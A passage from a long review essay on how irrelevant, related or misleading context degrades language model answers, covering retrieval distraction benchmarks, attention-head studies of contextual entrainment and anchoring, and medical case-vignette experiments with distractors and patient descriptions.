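| GPT-4 Turbo | Unrelated | 82.8 | 8.2 | 9.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Related | 75.8 | 15.0 | 9.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Unrelated | 22.2 | 5.5 | 72.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Related | 49.2 | 22.5 | 28.3 |
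| Gemini Pro | Unrelated | 20.5 | 5.3 | 74.2 |
| Gemini Pro | Related | 44.4 | 10.3 | 45.3 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that related passages mislead models more, and the figures for GPT-4 Turbo support this. The results for the other two models are harder to interpret. With a related passage, they switched answers more often but also kept their original answer about twice as often, because they gave far fewer "not sure" answers. Among definite answers, Gemini Pro's were wrong about 21% of the time with unrelated passages and 19% with related ones. An unrelated passage also affects the answer when it changes a correct answer to an unsure one, even if the model doesn't repeat anything from the passage.

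The multiple-choice format probably exaggerates the switching, since it lists Baltimore as a possible answer. In a harder test with three related passages and one that supported the original answer, Llama 2 7B switched 42.4% of the time with multiple choice and 14.1% of the time when it answered in its own words.

These studies agree more than their titles suggest. Related passages usually do more harm than random ones, and the apparent benefit of random ones mostly disappears with a sensible prompt. Random documents did lower scores in NoisyBench, but they were much longer, so the effect of a document's subject still needs to be separated from the effect of its length.

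### Separating topic from length

*MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for testing models with irrelevant documents. It has 270 questions about 85 long documents, such as research papers, product manuals and financial reports. Each question appears with its source document alone, and with two or four more documents that are either hard negatives or random. The hard negatives came from searches, and software and people checked that they didn't reveal the answer.

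The random documents are the hard negatives for other questions. This is a clever control, because both groups contain the same kinds of document, all 10 to 40 pages long, and differ mainly in whether they match the question's topic. The scores, as percentages of questions answered correctly, were:

| Model | Source only | 2 hard negatives | 2 random | 4 hard negatives | 4 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
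| gpt-5-mini | 76.3 | 73.7 | 76.7 | 70.7 | 74.8 |
| gemini-3.5-flash | 73.3 | 71.1 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 71.1 |
| grok-4.3 | 74.4 | 73.3 | 72.6 | 68.2 | 70.7 |

For gpt-5-mini, hard negatives lowered accuracy more than random documents did at both set sizes, by 3.0 and 4.1 points. The second gap is only 11 questions. Luo and colleagues pooled the two comparisons and calculated that a difference this large would arise by chance about 1.6% of the time (p = 0.016). But both comparisons use the same questions, and the set of four hard negatives includes the set of two, so pooling adds less evidence than it seems to. Each model also answered each version only once. The other two models show no consistent difference between hard negatives and random documents.

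The lengths aren't perfectly matched either. With two added documents, the median prompt was 11% longer when they were hard negatives than when they were random, and with four it was 6% longer. Luo and colleagues say they can't fully separate the effect of length from the effect of topic, but their results suggest that the difference in length matters little. Four random documents added about 246,000 characters to the median prompt and lowered gpt-5-mini's score by 1.5 points. At that rate, the extra 20,000 to 28,000 characters in the hard-negative prompts would lower it by less than 0.2 points.

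So topic probably matters more than length for gpt-5-mini, but the effect is small, and smaller than in *The Distracting Effect*, where a single passage could lower scores by 11 points. *MUDDLE* tested newer models, which may explain some of the difference, but *The Distracting Effect* also selected the passages that models found most distracting, while *MUDDLE* used any relevant-looking documents that passed its checks. *MUDDLE*'s results are probably closer to what a user would experience.

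### One unsuitable item among twenty

Search results usually mix good and bad material, so it matters whether a small amount of bad material has a correspondingly small effect. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Context Engineering for Trustworthiness*, found that it doesn't. They adapted the Rescorla-Wagner model, a theory of how animals learn to associate signals with outcomes. Let *V* be the probability that a model bases its answer on one type of material. In simplified form, adding another piece of that type changes *V* by

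change in V = k × (1 − V)

where *k* is roughly constant. The less influence a type of material already has, the more the next piece adds. If *V* starts at 0 and *k* is 0.2, the first three pieces raise it to 20%, 36% and 49%. Three out of 20 equally influential pieces would raise it only to 15%. This is what Wang and colleagues mean when they say that models tend to take up the less prevalent material in a mixed context. Rare material doesn't outweigh everything else, but each piece of it counts for more than its share.

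In one experiment, researchers took 20 segments of text and replaced some of the useful ones with fake news, hate speech, private data or false statements. They also moved the segments around so that position couldn't explain the result. Qwen2's response quality score fell from 74.1 to 61.9 with one bad segment and to 47.8 with 19, so the first bad segment caused nearly half of the total loss. For GPT-4o, a single piece of fake news lowered quality by 23%.

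The scoring method may partly explain why quality falls steeply at first and then gently. Response quality is the average of two scores, one for agreement with a reference answer and one for leaving out inappropriate content. An answer can't repeat inappropriate material from a context that contains none, so the first bad segment creates a new way to lose points. A grader who marks down any answer that includes such material would produce the same pattern. Hate speech or fake news may also attract a model's attention for reasons that don't apply to a dull irrelevant document.

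Cuconasu and colleagues' figures offer some independent support, because they show the same pattern without any offensive or deliberately false content. Adding one hard negative to the useful passage lowered Llama 2's score by 13.6 points, and adding 17 more lowered it by only another 5. But in *MUDDLE*, the second pair of hard negatives lowered gpt-5-mini's score about as much as the first, so the pattern isn't universal.

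### Following a wrong document and ignoring a right one

A model that ignored retrieved text would never be distracted by it, but it also couldn't answer questions that its training didn't cover. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured how often six models gave retrieved text too much weight or too little. They wrote 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, Olympic records and recent news, each with a document that contained the answer. They then altered the answers in the documents, multiplying some numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10 and changing names slightly or drastically, so that Bob Green became Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

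When GPT-4o had answered correctly without a document, it adopted the wrong answer from an altered document 60.8% of the time. Claude 3 Opus did so 31.3% of the time. Models much less often made the opposite error, keeping their own wrong answer when the document was right in only 4% to 7% of cases. They sometimes gave an answer that matched neither, so in total they failed to use a correct document in between 10% (GPT-4o) and 21% (Llama 3) of cases.

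An altered drug dose bears directly on the question, so adopting it is a case of believing a false statement, not of salience bias. It may not even be a bad policy. GPT-4o answered 46.7% of the questions correctly without a document. Suppose that 95% of the documents a system retrieves are correct, and that the model's mistakes are unrelated to the documents'. When exactly one of them is right, the odds in favour of the document are

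(0.95 × 0.533) ÷ (0.467 × 0.05) ≈ 22

A model should then follow the document unless it has a strong reason to trust its own answer. The models behaved somewhat like this, following the document less often when the altered answer was further from the truth and when they assigned a high probability to their own answer. But GPT-4o followed altered documents about twice as often as Claude 3 Opus, although the two were almost equally accurate without documents.

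Wu, Wu and Zou also added four more documents picked by a similarity search. With the correct document present, Claude 3 Opus's accuracy fell from 93.9% to 84.3%, and GPT-4o's from 94.1% to 92.2%. The rate at which GPT-4o adopted an altered answer also fell, from 58.2% to 38.3% in this comparison. The extra text weakened the influence of the one document that addressed the question, whether that document was right or wrong, which is similar to the dilution effect in people.

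In *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*, Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026) compared Falcon-3-10B's answers to each question with and without passages from Wikipedia. Retrieval improved the average answer in all three collections of questions, but in one of them, HotpotQA, it made more than 30% of the answers worse. Many of those losses may be trivial, because the measures of quality are continuous and a slightly different wording can lower them.

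### News articles and forecasts

Forecasting is a harder test of how models weigh documents, because no article can state the answer. Karkar and Chopra (2025), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, gave four models 150 yes-or-no questions from prediction markets, 25 in each of six categories. The models answered once without help and once with up to ten news excerpts from before the question's creation date. The paper says that news sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. Adding up its results by category gives the number of correct answers out of 150:

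| Model | Without news | With news |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94 | 99 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99 | 94 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 88 |

These differences are too small to show that news made any of the models better or worse overall. The changes within categories look larger. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 68% to 40% on entertainment and GPT-4.1 rose from 40% to 68% on finance, each a difference of seven questions out of 25. All four models improved on finance and three got worse on entertainment, but this is only suggestive.

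The paper also reports Brier scores, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), where lower is better. Some of these scores can't be right. If a model answers "yes" when its probability is above 50% and "no" otherwise, the squared difference is at most 0.25 for a correct answer and at most 1 for a wrong one. GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitics questions correctly without news, so its Brier score there can be at most 0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.34, but the paper gives 0.40. The most likely explanation is that the model sometimes reported its confidence in the answer "no", and the scoring treated this as the probability of "yes".

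The individual cases are more useful than the totals. One question was whether applications to MATS would open in March. Without news articles, the model took MATS to be an academic programme and correctly said yes. When the search returned articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials, the model switched to no. These articles were hard negatives in the strict sense, because they matched the name but had no bearing on the question. In another case, a model switched from no to yes on whether the S&P 500 share index would be above 6,050 on a certain day after it was given headlines about record highs. The new answer was wrong, but the headlines were relevant, and one wrong answer can't show that the model gave them too much weight.

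A larger experiment gives a clearer result for small models. Lu and Zhang (2026) mainly study planted news in *The Corroboration Illusion*, but they first tested their forecasters with genuine articles on 500 questions. Retrieved news worsened the Brier score from 0.159 to 0.250 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.192 to 0.226 for Hermes-3-8B. Both models became slightly better at giving higher probabilities to events that happened than to events that didn't, so the articles did contain useful information. But the news also raised the forecasts in general. Qwen's average probability rose from 33% to 49%, although only 15% of the events happened. Reading about a possible event seems to have made it look likely, whether or not the article contained much evidence for it. Forecasting 15% every time would have scored 0.127, better than either model with or without articles.

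## Measurements inside the models

Comparing a model's answers to paired prompts can show that an irrelevant detail affected the answer, but not how. When a model's weights are public, researchers can also record the numbers it computes while producing an answer, alter some of them and see whether the answer changes.

### Attention heads and logits

Llama 3.1 8B represents each token in the prompt as a long list of numbers, which its 32 layers revise in turn. Each layer contains 32 attention heads. A head gives a weight to the current token and every earlier one, with the weights adding up to 1, and uses them to mix information from those tokens. The layer then adds the output of every head to the current token's list:

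new list = old list + output of head 1 + … + output of head 32

Next, a component called a feed-forward network processes each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's list into a logit, or raw score, for every token in its vocabulary. The gap between two logits determines how much more probable one token is than the other:

P(Europe) ÷ P(Asia) = e^(logit of Europe − logit of Asia)

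A logit gap of 8 makes "Europe" e^8, or about 3,000, times as probable as "Asia". If the logit of "Asia" rises by 4, "Europe" is only e^4, or about 55, times as probable.

Researchers switch off an attention head by replacing its output with zeros while the rest of the model runs. If a word then loses the extra probability it gained from appearing in the context, the head was contributing to that gain. But removing any part of a model can disturb it, so a fair test also requires switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads for comparison.

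### One word before the question

Niu and colleagues studied contextual entrainment with simple facts, such as capital cities and the colours of fruit. They put one of four kinds of context before each question. For "Greece is located on the continent of", the contexts would look like this:

- Related: "Japan is in Asia", a true statement of the same kind about something else.
- Irrelevant: "Bananas are yellow", a true statement of a different kind.
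- Random: "Promotion", a single word drawn at random from a large collection of English texts.
- Counterfactual: "Japan is in Africa", a false statement about something else.

Words became more probable after appearing in the context in all five models tested: GPT-2 XL, two sizes of Llama 2, and Llama 3.1 8B with and without instruction tuning. The probability of a word from an irrelevant or random context typically started between 0.00001 and 0.001 and rose 10- to 100-fold. Even putting the single word "Asia" before the question about Greece makes the model more likely to answer "Asia".

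These are the average probabilities for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Context | Word from the context, before | Word from the context, after | Correct answer, before | Correct answer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related | 0.48% | 3% | 39% | 47% |
| Irrelevant | 0.008% | 0.25% | 38% | 35% |
| Random | 0.034% | 0.35% | 38% | 34% |

Even after a tenfold rise, the random word has only about one chance in 300 of being the next token. The correct answer loses more than ten times as much probability as the random word gains. Most of the lost probability must therefore go to words that were not in the context, and copying can't explain that part of the loss.

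Grice's maxim of relevance alone doesn't easily explain the result for random words. A listener might take "Asia" as a hint about Greece, but wouldn't take "Promotion" as a hint about the colour of a mango. A model trained to predict text still has some reason to raise the probability of words in the prompt, because words that have appeared once in a document tend to appear again. This may improve its predictions about documents in general, but it doesn't help the model answer a question about mangoes.

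The effect also depends on the statement's meaning. In these experiments, false statements such as "Japan is in Africa" had a stronger effect than true ones such as "Japan is in Asia". The two statements have the same form and length, so a mechanism that only registered which words had appeared should raise "Africa" and "Asia" equally. Believing the false statement would not by itself explain the difference, because the statement is about Japan and the question is about Greece. The model's knowledge of Japan seems to affect how strongly it repeats the word.

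### Finding and switching off the heads

To find the heads responsible, Niu and colleagues gave each of Llama 3.1 8B's 1,024 heads an adjustable on-off switch. They used gradient descent, the method used to train the models, to find a small set of heads whose removal would most raise the correct word's logit relative to the distracting word's. They ran a separate search for each kind of fact and tested each set on examples they had not used in the search.

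The search found 36 heads for capital cities, or 3.5% of the total, and between 30 and 110 for other kinds of fact, or roughly 3% to 11%. Niu and colleagues call these entrainment heads. In one example, the prompt contained the claim that the capital of Germany was Moscow, followed by a question about the capital of Nigeria. "Berlin" and "Moscow" were the second and fourth most probable next tokens. With the 36 heads turned off, the two cities fell to 53rd and 68th. The model's scores on tests of arithmetic, spelling correction and translation fell by only 0.2 to 3 percentage points.

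In the test examples about capitals, however, the correct answer ranked first whether the heads were on or off, so switching them off widened the margin but didn't correct any answers. The margin also became larger than it was without any context (13.20 logits against 10.76). This would be expected from a search that rewards a wide margin, but it means that the heads do more than carry the effect of the added sentence.

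The set of heads isn't unique either. Five repeat searches on capital cities each found between 60 and 96 heads. Any two of these sets shared 32% to 55% of their combined heads, compared with the 3% to 5% expected by chance. Niu and colleagues suggest that other heads can take over when some are switched off.

They also concluded that entrainment heads are specific to one kind of fact, although switching off the heads for capitals reduced entrainment for other kinds too. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, tested this on 19 kinds of relation, such as an animal's category or an object's material. They looked only at cases where the distracting sentence had clearly reduced the correct answer's lead. Switching off 80 heads found by searching all the relations together worked about as well as switching off 80 chosen for the relation being tested. Of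 the 80 shared heads, 75 were also found by at least one of the single-relation searches. Switching off random sets of heads did not help, and the main findings held in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Much of the apparent specialization therefore seems to come from different searches finding different parts of a common mechanism.

Entrainment heads resemble induction heads, which other researchers had found earlier, but the two respond to different patterns. An induction head continues a repeated sequence when the earlier words appear again as a trigger. If the prompt contains "Category 40 ids node struction" and later "Category 40 ids node", the head raises the probability of "struction". "Promotion" becomes more probable when it is placed before a question about mangoes, without any such trigger. The distinction is less clear for related contexts. "Japan is in Asia. Greece is in" repeats the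 words "is in", so induction heads could contribute to that effect.

### From copied words to wrong answers

A change in the probability of one word matters to users only if it changes what the model writes. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, let models answer in their own words. They put a true statement such as "Paris is part of France" before a question such as "Which country is Tokyo in?" and counted correct answers:

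| Model | Version | No context (%) | True but irrelevant statement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Base | 57.0 | 7.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Instruction-tuned | 80.8 | 74.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Base | 79.4 | 44.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruction-tuned | 79.2 | 73.0 |
| Mistral-7B | Base | 67.4 | 54.4 |
| Mistral-7B | Instruction-tuned | 80.8 | 81.4 |

The base models lost between 13 and 49 points. These models are trained only to continue text, so some may have written another statement about Paris instead of answering. Two of the instruction-tuned models lost about 6 points and the third lost none. People mostly use instruction-tuned models, so the problem is smaller in practice than in the base models' results.

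Liu and Chu again searched separately for each kind of fact, then looked for heads that appeared in at least half of the searches. These shared heads made up 2% to 4% of the total. Putting a sentence in the prompt multiplied the probability of each of its tokens as a continuation by a geometric mean of about 7.5, which fell to about 3 when the shared heads were switched off. Switching off random heads made almost no difference.

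The effect on accuracy was much smaller. In this part of the study, the irrelevant statement lowered average accuracy from 77.5% to 60.7%, and switching off the shared heads raised it only to 64.5%. Switching off the separate sets for each kind of fact removed almost all the entrainment but raised accuracy only to 62.1%. This also did more damage to the model, lowering accuracy by 6.8 points when there was no added statement, which may have hidden some of the benefit. Still, if copying were the main reason for the wrong answers, removing nearly all of it should have recovered more than 1.4 of the 16.8 lost points.

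### Where an anchor has its effect

Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, used activation patching to study which parts of a model carry the anchoring effect, in which numbers pull estimates towards them. They ran the model normally and then with a corrupted input, restoring parts of the original computation to see how much of the original answer came back. If restoring a part brings the answer back, that part carries information the answer depends on.

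They did this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten questions where it had already shown a clear anchoring effect. Six of these first asked whether the true value was higher or lower than the anchor, and four only mentioned an irrelevant number. In the six two-step questions, the anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered, but not clearly more than the words naming the subject of the question. Restoring them helped only before the middle layers. The model's own first answer, "higher" or "lower", barely mattered.

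Huang and colleagues conclude that anchoring is a shallow effect that happens early in the model, but their result is also consistent with later layers using the anchor's information. Once attention heads have moved that information to later positions in the prompt, restoring the anchor's own position does little. The experiment shows when the anchor's position stops mattering, which may be well before the model settles on an answer.

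Owusu and colleagues instead traced the connections between components, in base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each multiple-choice question, they measured the gap between the logit of the correct option and the logit of the option equal to the anchor. A connection scored highly if its activity differed between the slot-machine prompt and the control without a number, and if the gap was sensitive to that difference.

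They then checked the scores by keeping the highest-ranked connections as they were in the control prompt and giving everything else its values from the anchored prompt. The measure of success was

share recovered = (gap with these connections kept − gap with none kept) ÷ (gap in the control prompt − gap with none kept)

Averaged over circuits of different sizes, the best method for ranking connections recovered between 92% and 97% of the effect. Ranking whole components, such as attention heads, recovered at most 71%. The effect therefore seems to depend on particular connections between components, and a short list of "anchoring heads" would miss much of it.

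The routes were mostly in the earlier layers in Llama, consistent with Huang and colleagues' findings, but mostly in the middle and later layers in Qwen. Both studies used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so their agreement is evidence about that model more than about language models in general.

Within each model, low and high anchors shared about two thirds of their top 5% of connections, and a circuit found with low anchors worked almost as well for high ones. The base and instruction-tuned versions of a model also shared about two thirds of these connections, and the effect occurred at roughly the same depth in both. Despite this overlap, their circuits were not always interchangeable. For low anchors, the top 5% of connections in the base Qwen model recovered 92% of the gap, but the top 5% from its instruction-tuned version recovered only 29% when used in the base model.

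The logit gap is also an imperfect measure of anchoring. Its correlation with the shift in the model's estimates ranged from 0.18 to 0.75, and was lowest for the instruction-tuned Llama model with high anchors. A circuit that explains most of the gap can therefore leave much of the change in the estimates unexplained.

### Attention to memories and distractors

Two of the benchmark papers measured attention weights, which is easier than switching off attention heads. In *OP-Bench*, Hu and colleagues found that, after correcting for length, models gave retrieved memories more than twice as much attention on average as the user's question. They call this "memory hijacking" and consider it one of the causes of over-personalization. Lee and colleagues similarly report that models in *NoisyBench* gave disproportionate attention to distractors, especially when the models answered wrongly.

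But a high attention weight doesn't show that a token changed the answer. An attention head multiplies the weight by numbers that represent the token's content, so the effect depends on both. If each token's content were a single number, a token with a weight of 0.6 and content of 0.1 would contribute 0.06, while one with a weight of 0.1 and content of 5 would contribute 0.5. Later layers may also cancel what a head adds or not use it. And a model may have to attend to a memory to work out that it's irrelevant.

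There is also no obvious correct ratio to compare with the factor of two. Hu and colleagues found the same imbalance across all their tasks, including one that asks about the user's interests, where drawing on memories is often appropriate. Because the ratio is high whether or not using memories is appropriate, it can't be used to tell good use of memory from bad. The link between attention to distractors and wrong answers in *NoisyBench* is more informative, but hard questions might cause both.

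Switching off attention heads avoids most of these problems because researchers change the computation and measure the result. An equivalent test for memories would block attention to the irrelevant ones and check whether unwanted personal references disappear while helpful ones remain.

### Larger models and longer answers

Most of these experiments used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so it matters whether their findings hold as models grow. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, measured contextual entrainment in seven Cerebras-GPT models, the largest 117 times the size of the smallest. They fitted the results to a power law:

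entrainment = a × (number of parameters)^b

For random words, b was about 0.22, so entrainment grew with model size. The average increase in the word's logit went from 0.82 in the smallest model to 1.97 in the largest. For false statements, b was about −0.33, and the average increase dropped from 9.69 to 2.30. The older Pythia models showed the same pattern.

The false statements were about the subject of the question, such as "The capital of Germany is Munich" before a question about Germany's capital. The decline therefore mainly shows that larger models are less likely to be misled by false statements. The increase for random words is better evidence about salience bias, and suggests that size alone won't remove it. But the largest model had only 13 billion parameters, and a curve fitted to old base models is weak evidence about much larger models with different training.

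Liu and Chu tested newer families, including models with up to 72 billion parameters, and found a different trend for whole sentences. They put one opinion in the prompt before a question about something else. The larger the model, the less this raised the probability of repeating the opinion word for word, but the more it raised the probability of other opinion statements. Larger models may copy less, while the prompt's topic or style may influence them more. If so, a search for repeated words would miss much of the influence, just as it would miss GPT-4o's move from a blue pan to blueberry pancakes.

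The short prompts are a more serious limitation than the size of the models. Niu and colleagues measured one token after a context of at most a sentence or two, and Zheng and Shi allowed only single-token answers. Liu and Chu studied whole sentences but turned off written reasoning in the one model family that had it. In a long answer, every word the model writes joins the context for the next, so a copied word's influence could grow. But written reasoning could also help the model identify a detail as irrelevant and ignore it. Next-token measurements can't show which happens more often when a current system writes several pages.

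## Case-vignette studies of medical decisions

Medicine offers the fullest evidence on how irrelevant details affect a model's advice. Medical schools and researchers have long used vignettes, short written cases that end in a question about diagnosis or treatment. An experimenter can create a paired prompt by adding a sentence that doesn't change the illness, and can get the correct answer from clinicians or published guidelines. Researchers can also compare models with doctors on the same cases, which the arithmetic experiments did not do.

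Real consultations contain plenty of irrelevant material. Patients chat, relatives offer opinions, and some clinics now use software that drafts notes from the conversation. But the details experimenters have added to their cases range from small talk to invented test results, and only some of them are irrelevant.

### Remarks that name a wrong diagnosis

In one test question, a 46-year-old man is lying on the floor outside his apartment. He is drowsy, smells of alcohol and slurs his speech, but his blood alcohol is only 0.04%. The question then mentions that his aunt has a friend who carries candy because of low blood sugar. GPT-4o diagnosed the man with low blood sugar and gave the candy as one of its reasons.

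Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are easily distracted*, built the MedDistractQA test from questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. For each question, GPT-4o took a medical term from a randomly chosen wrong answer and wrote a sentence that used the term but had no bearing on the case. Some sentences used the term in a nonmedical sense, such as "The patient's zodiac sign is Cancer". Others gave the illness to a bystander, such as an aunt's friend, or to an animal, such as an aunt's fish that had a heart attack.

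Accuracy fell by between 2.2 and 17.8 points with the nonmedical uses, depending on the model, and by between 1.3 and 17.9 points with the bystanders. The average losses were:

| Type of model | Nonmedical use (points lost) | Bystander (points lost) |
|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| Open, general | 10.9 | 10.6 |
| Open, trained further on medicine | 10.0 | 9.0 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 were among the least affected. Part of the gap between the groups probably comes from their accuracy on the original questions, since models that did better on those also lost less accuracy. If a remark cuts a model's odds of answering correctly by a third, a model that starts at 90% falls to about 86%, and one that starts at 60% falls to 50%. These losses of about 4 and 10 points are close to the averages in the table, even though the remark changes both models' odds by the same factor.

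The losses are limited evidence about real patients because every remark GPT-4o wrote repeats a term from one of the listed wrong answers, so the model reads that term twice. In ordinary notes, a stray remark would match a likely diagnosis only by chance. Like the hard negatives in *NoisyBench*, these remarks test how models cope with text designed to mislead them.

The exam format may also encourage the mistake because, as with the arithmetic problems, it gives a model some reason to look for a use for every sentence. In another question, a boy has pain when urinating, and the model must identify the type of virus responsible. The added sentence says the patient joked about a mystery novel with a plot as twisted as single-stranded DNA. GPT-4o called this a "hint" and chose the single-stranded DNA virus, while noting that this virus isn't typically associated with urinary infections. These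 results can't show whether models also look for a use for every sentence in patients' records.

### Small talk and textbook passages

Safrai, Azaria and Aljamaan (2024), in *Does small talk with a medical provider affect ChatGPT's medical counsel?*, added small talk that was irrelevant to the answers to 122 licensing-exam questions. They asked 35 people to write sentences about their recent activities, as if to a friend, and rewrote these in the third person (for example, "The person biked to the park and watched the birds for an hour"). They put one of these after every sentence of each question, so about half the sentences in each prompt were small talk.

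ChatGPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 66.8% to 56.6%. Most of the loss was on questions without answer options, where accuracy fell from 61.5% to 44.3%. ChatGPT-4's accuracy didn't change, staying at 83.6% with answer options and 67.2% without them.

Dozens of words about bicycles and coffee shops did not measurably harm ChatGPT-4's performance, while a single sentence about candy could mislead the later GPT-4o. This fits the arithmetic and retrieval results, in which on-topic distractors did more harm than off-topic ones. The comparison is rough, however, because the questions and models differ. Safrai and colleagues' experiment was also small, with 122 multiple-choice questions, so a loss of 3.7 points, the average for proprietary models in the bystander test, would be only four or five questions.

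Even text from a good source can lower a model's accuracy, which is a harder problem for anyone building a medical RAG system. Vishwanath and colleagues also gave the models passages that a search had picked from *Harrison's Principles of Internal Medicine*, a standard textbook. Most models became less accurate, with changes ranging from a loss of 10.3 points to a gain of 1.9. Passages that matched the question more closely did no better.

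This doesn't show that the models gave irrelevant passages too much weight. The paper describes the passages as high-quality context in one place and the experiment as a test of poor retrieval in another, so it's unclear how many of the passages helped to answer the question. Testing unrelated passages of the same length would have shown how much of the loss came from the extra text alone. Models that lost more from the added remarks also tended to lose more from the textbook passages, but this relationship accounted for less than a fifth of the variation between models.

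### Doctors and ChatGPT on the same cases

*Bias Sensitivity in Diagnostic Decision-Making* (Schmidt, Rotgans and Mamede, 2024) provides the best comparison with doctors. It tested ChatGPT on 42 vignettes from five earlier psychology experiments in which 265 Dutch doctors in training had given diagnoses.

One experiment added prominent findings that point to the wrong disease. Two described the patient as either neutral or disruptive, for example aggressive or contemptuous. In the last two, the participants first dealt with a different disease that resembled the ones in the cases to come. These are the percentages of correct diagnoses without and with the biasing material:

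| Biasing material | Doctors | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading findings, at the start | 54 → 39 | 58 → 25 | 50 → 33 |
| Misleading findings, at the end | 54 → 44 | 58 → 34 | 50 → 33 |
| Disruptive patient, first experiment | 64 → 54 | 67 → 50 | 67 → 67 |
| Disruptive patient, second experiment | 51 → 41 | 63 → 50 | 63 → 50 |
| Earlier look-alike, first experiment | 55 → 39 | 75 → 75 | 25 → 25 |
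| Earlier look-alike, second experiment | 70 → 56 | 50 → 50 | not tested |

Misleading findings reduced GPT-4's accuracy more than the doctors', and both did worse when the findings came first. But these findings are relevant to the diagnosis. One case of stomach cancer was changed to say that the patient smoked, had long taken anti-inflammatory painkillers and had a father with a stomach ulcer, all of which are evidence for an ulcer. The original patient had cancer, but nobody knows which diagnosis would be most common among patients who also had the added history. A doctor or model that moved towards an ulcer may therefore have weighed the evidence correctly and still been marked wrong.

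A patient's disruptive behaviour is closer to an irrelevant detail, although confusion or aggression can be a symptom. GPT-4's score fell by 17 and 13 points in the two experiments on this, and the doctors' score fell by 10 in each. The sets of cases were small, and one changed diagnosis would lower a score by 17 points in a set of six or 13 in a set of eight. Schmidt and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between GPT-4 and the doctors in these experiments. They told GPT-4 to give diagnoses without explanations, so it couldn't reason in writing first.

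In the look-alike experiments, by contrast, an earlier disease misled the doctors but left ChatGPT's accuracy unchanged, even when the researchers asked it to keep that disease in mind. Schmidt and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT is vulnerable only to material inside the case. That is a plausible reading of a few cases, but it wouldn't hold for every use of a model, since the experiments with automated judges showed that a score from an earlier attempt can affect a new grade.

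### Typing, tone and descriptions of the patient

The way a patient writes can also change a model's advice. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) made nine kinds of changes to messages about cancer care and health questions from Reddit. They swapped or removed the patient's gender, made the tone more uncertain or more "colorful", and added exclamation marks, typing errors, extra spaces, or all-capital or all-lowercase text. GPT-4 and three open models then advised the patient, mainly on whether to manage the problem at home, see a clinician, or get a test or other medical resource.

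Altering the message changed the advice about managing at home more often than rerunning the original did, by 5.4 to 12.9 percentage points. The largest increase came from colorful language, but a small Llama model wrote those versions and may have altered more than the tone. A simple program made the changes to punctuation, spacing, spelling and capitals, which can hardly have altered the medical facts. These changes still produced increases of 5.4 to 7.0 points.

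On average, more than half of the shift was towards staying at home. Cases in which a model switched to home care when clinicians thought the patient needed more rose by about 4 points. Overall accuracy on these messages didn't change, which is possible if other answers improved. Errors in one direction will rise whenever answers become less stable, so not all of the 4-point rise is evidence of a bias towards less care. But where missing a serious illness is worse than an unnecessary appointment, replacing unnecessary appointments with missed illnesses does harm even if the total number of errors stays the same.

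Adding extra spaces, like the gibberish that Zhang and colleagues put before questions, mainly shows how much answers change when the text changes at all. In a second test with 1,333 exam-style cases, all seven alterations lowered diagnostic accuracy, by 5 to 9 points. Similar losses from such different alterations suggest a general sensitivity to altered text, or some difference in how the original and altered cases were run.

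Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, asked whether people react the same way. They collected answers to the same three questions about 800 versions of cases from four models and 36 medical students, whom the paper calls clinicians. They conclude that gender and style influence models more than they influence people.

The study's measure, mutual information, doesn't support this conclusion well. It captures how much knowing the answer to the original case helps predict the answer to the altered one, and its maximum depends on how varied the answers are. If neither ever changes an answer, a person who says yes to half the cases scores 1 bit, while a model that says yes to 2% of them scores only 0.14 bits. A person who says yes half the time but changes one answer in five scores 0.28 bits, twice as much as that model. The models in this study almost never recommended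 managing at home and almost always recommended tests or other resources, so low scores were likely whether or not gender and style affected them.

The results for AI-written text are clearer because they don't depend on this measure. When GPT-4 turned a case into a simulated conversation and then summarized the conversation, the students recommended managing at home over 30% more often, while the models' average recommendations hardly changed. The summary may have left out important facts, in which case the students were right to respond differently. Either way, a clinician who reads a model's summary may decide differently from one who reads the original.

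Some of the largest effects come from descriptions of who the patient is. A study summarized in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each repeated with 32 different descriptions of the patient. The models recommended a mental health assessment roughly six to seven times as often for patients described as LGBTQIA+ as for other groups, although the clinical facts were the same. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks?*, repeated the design on GPT-5 with 500 cases. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, GPT-5 recommended mental health screening in every case, compared with 41% to 73% for similar groups with GPT-4o.

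Some illnesses are more common in some groups than in others, so a label can be informative. But a difference in average risk can't justify the same recommendation for every patient in the group, regardless of why they came to the emergency department. These results are therefore good evidence that models give some personal details too much weight. They also show that newer models aren't necessarily better.

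### Invented findings and false rules

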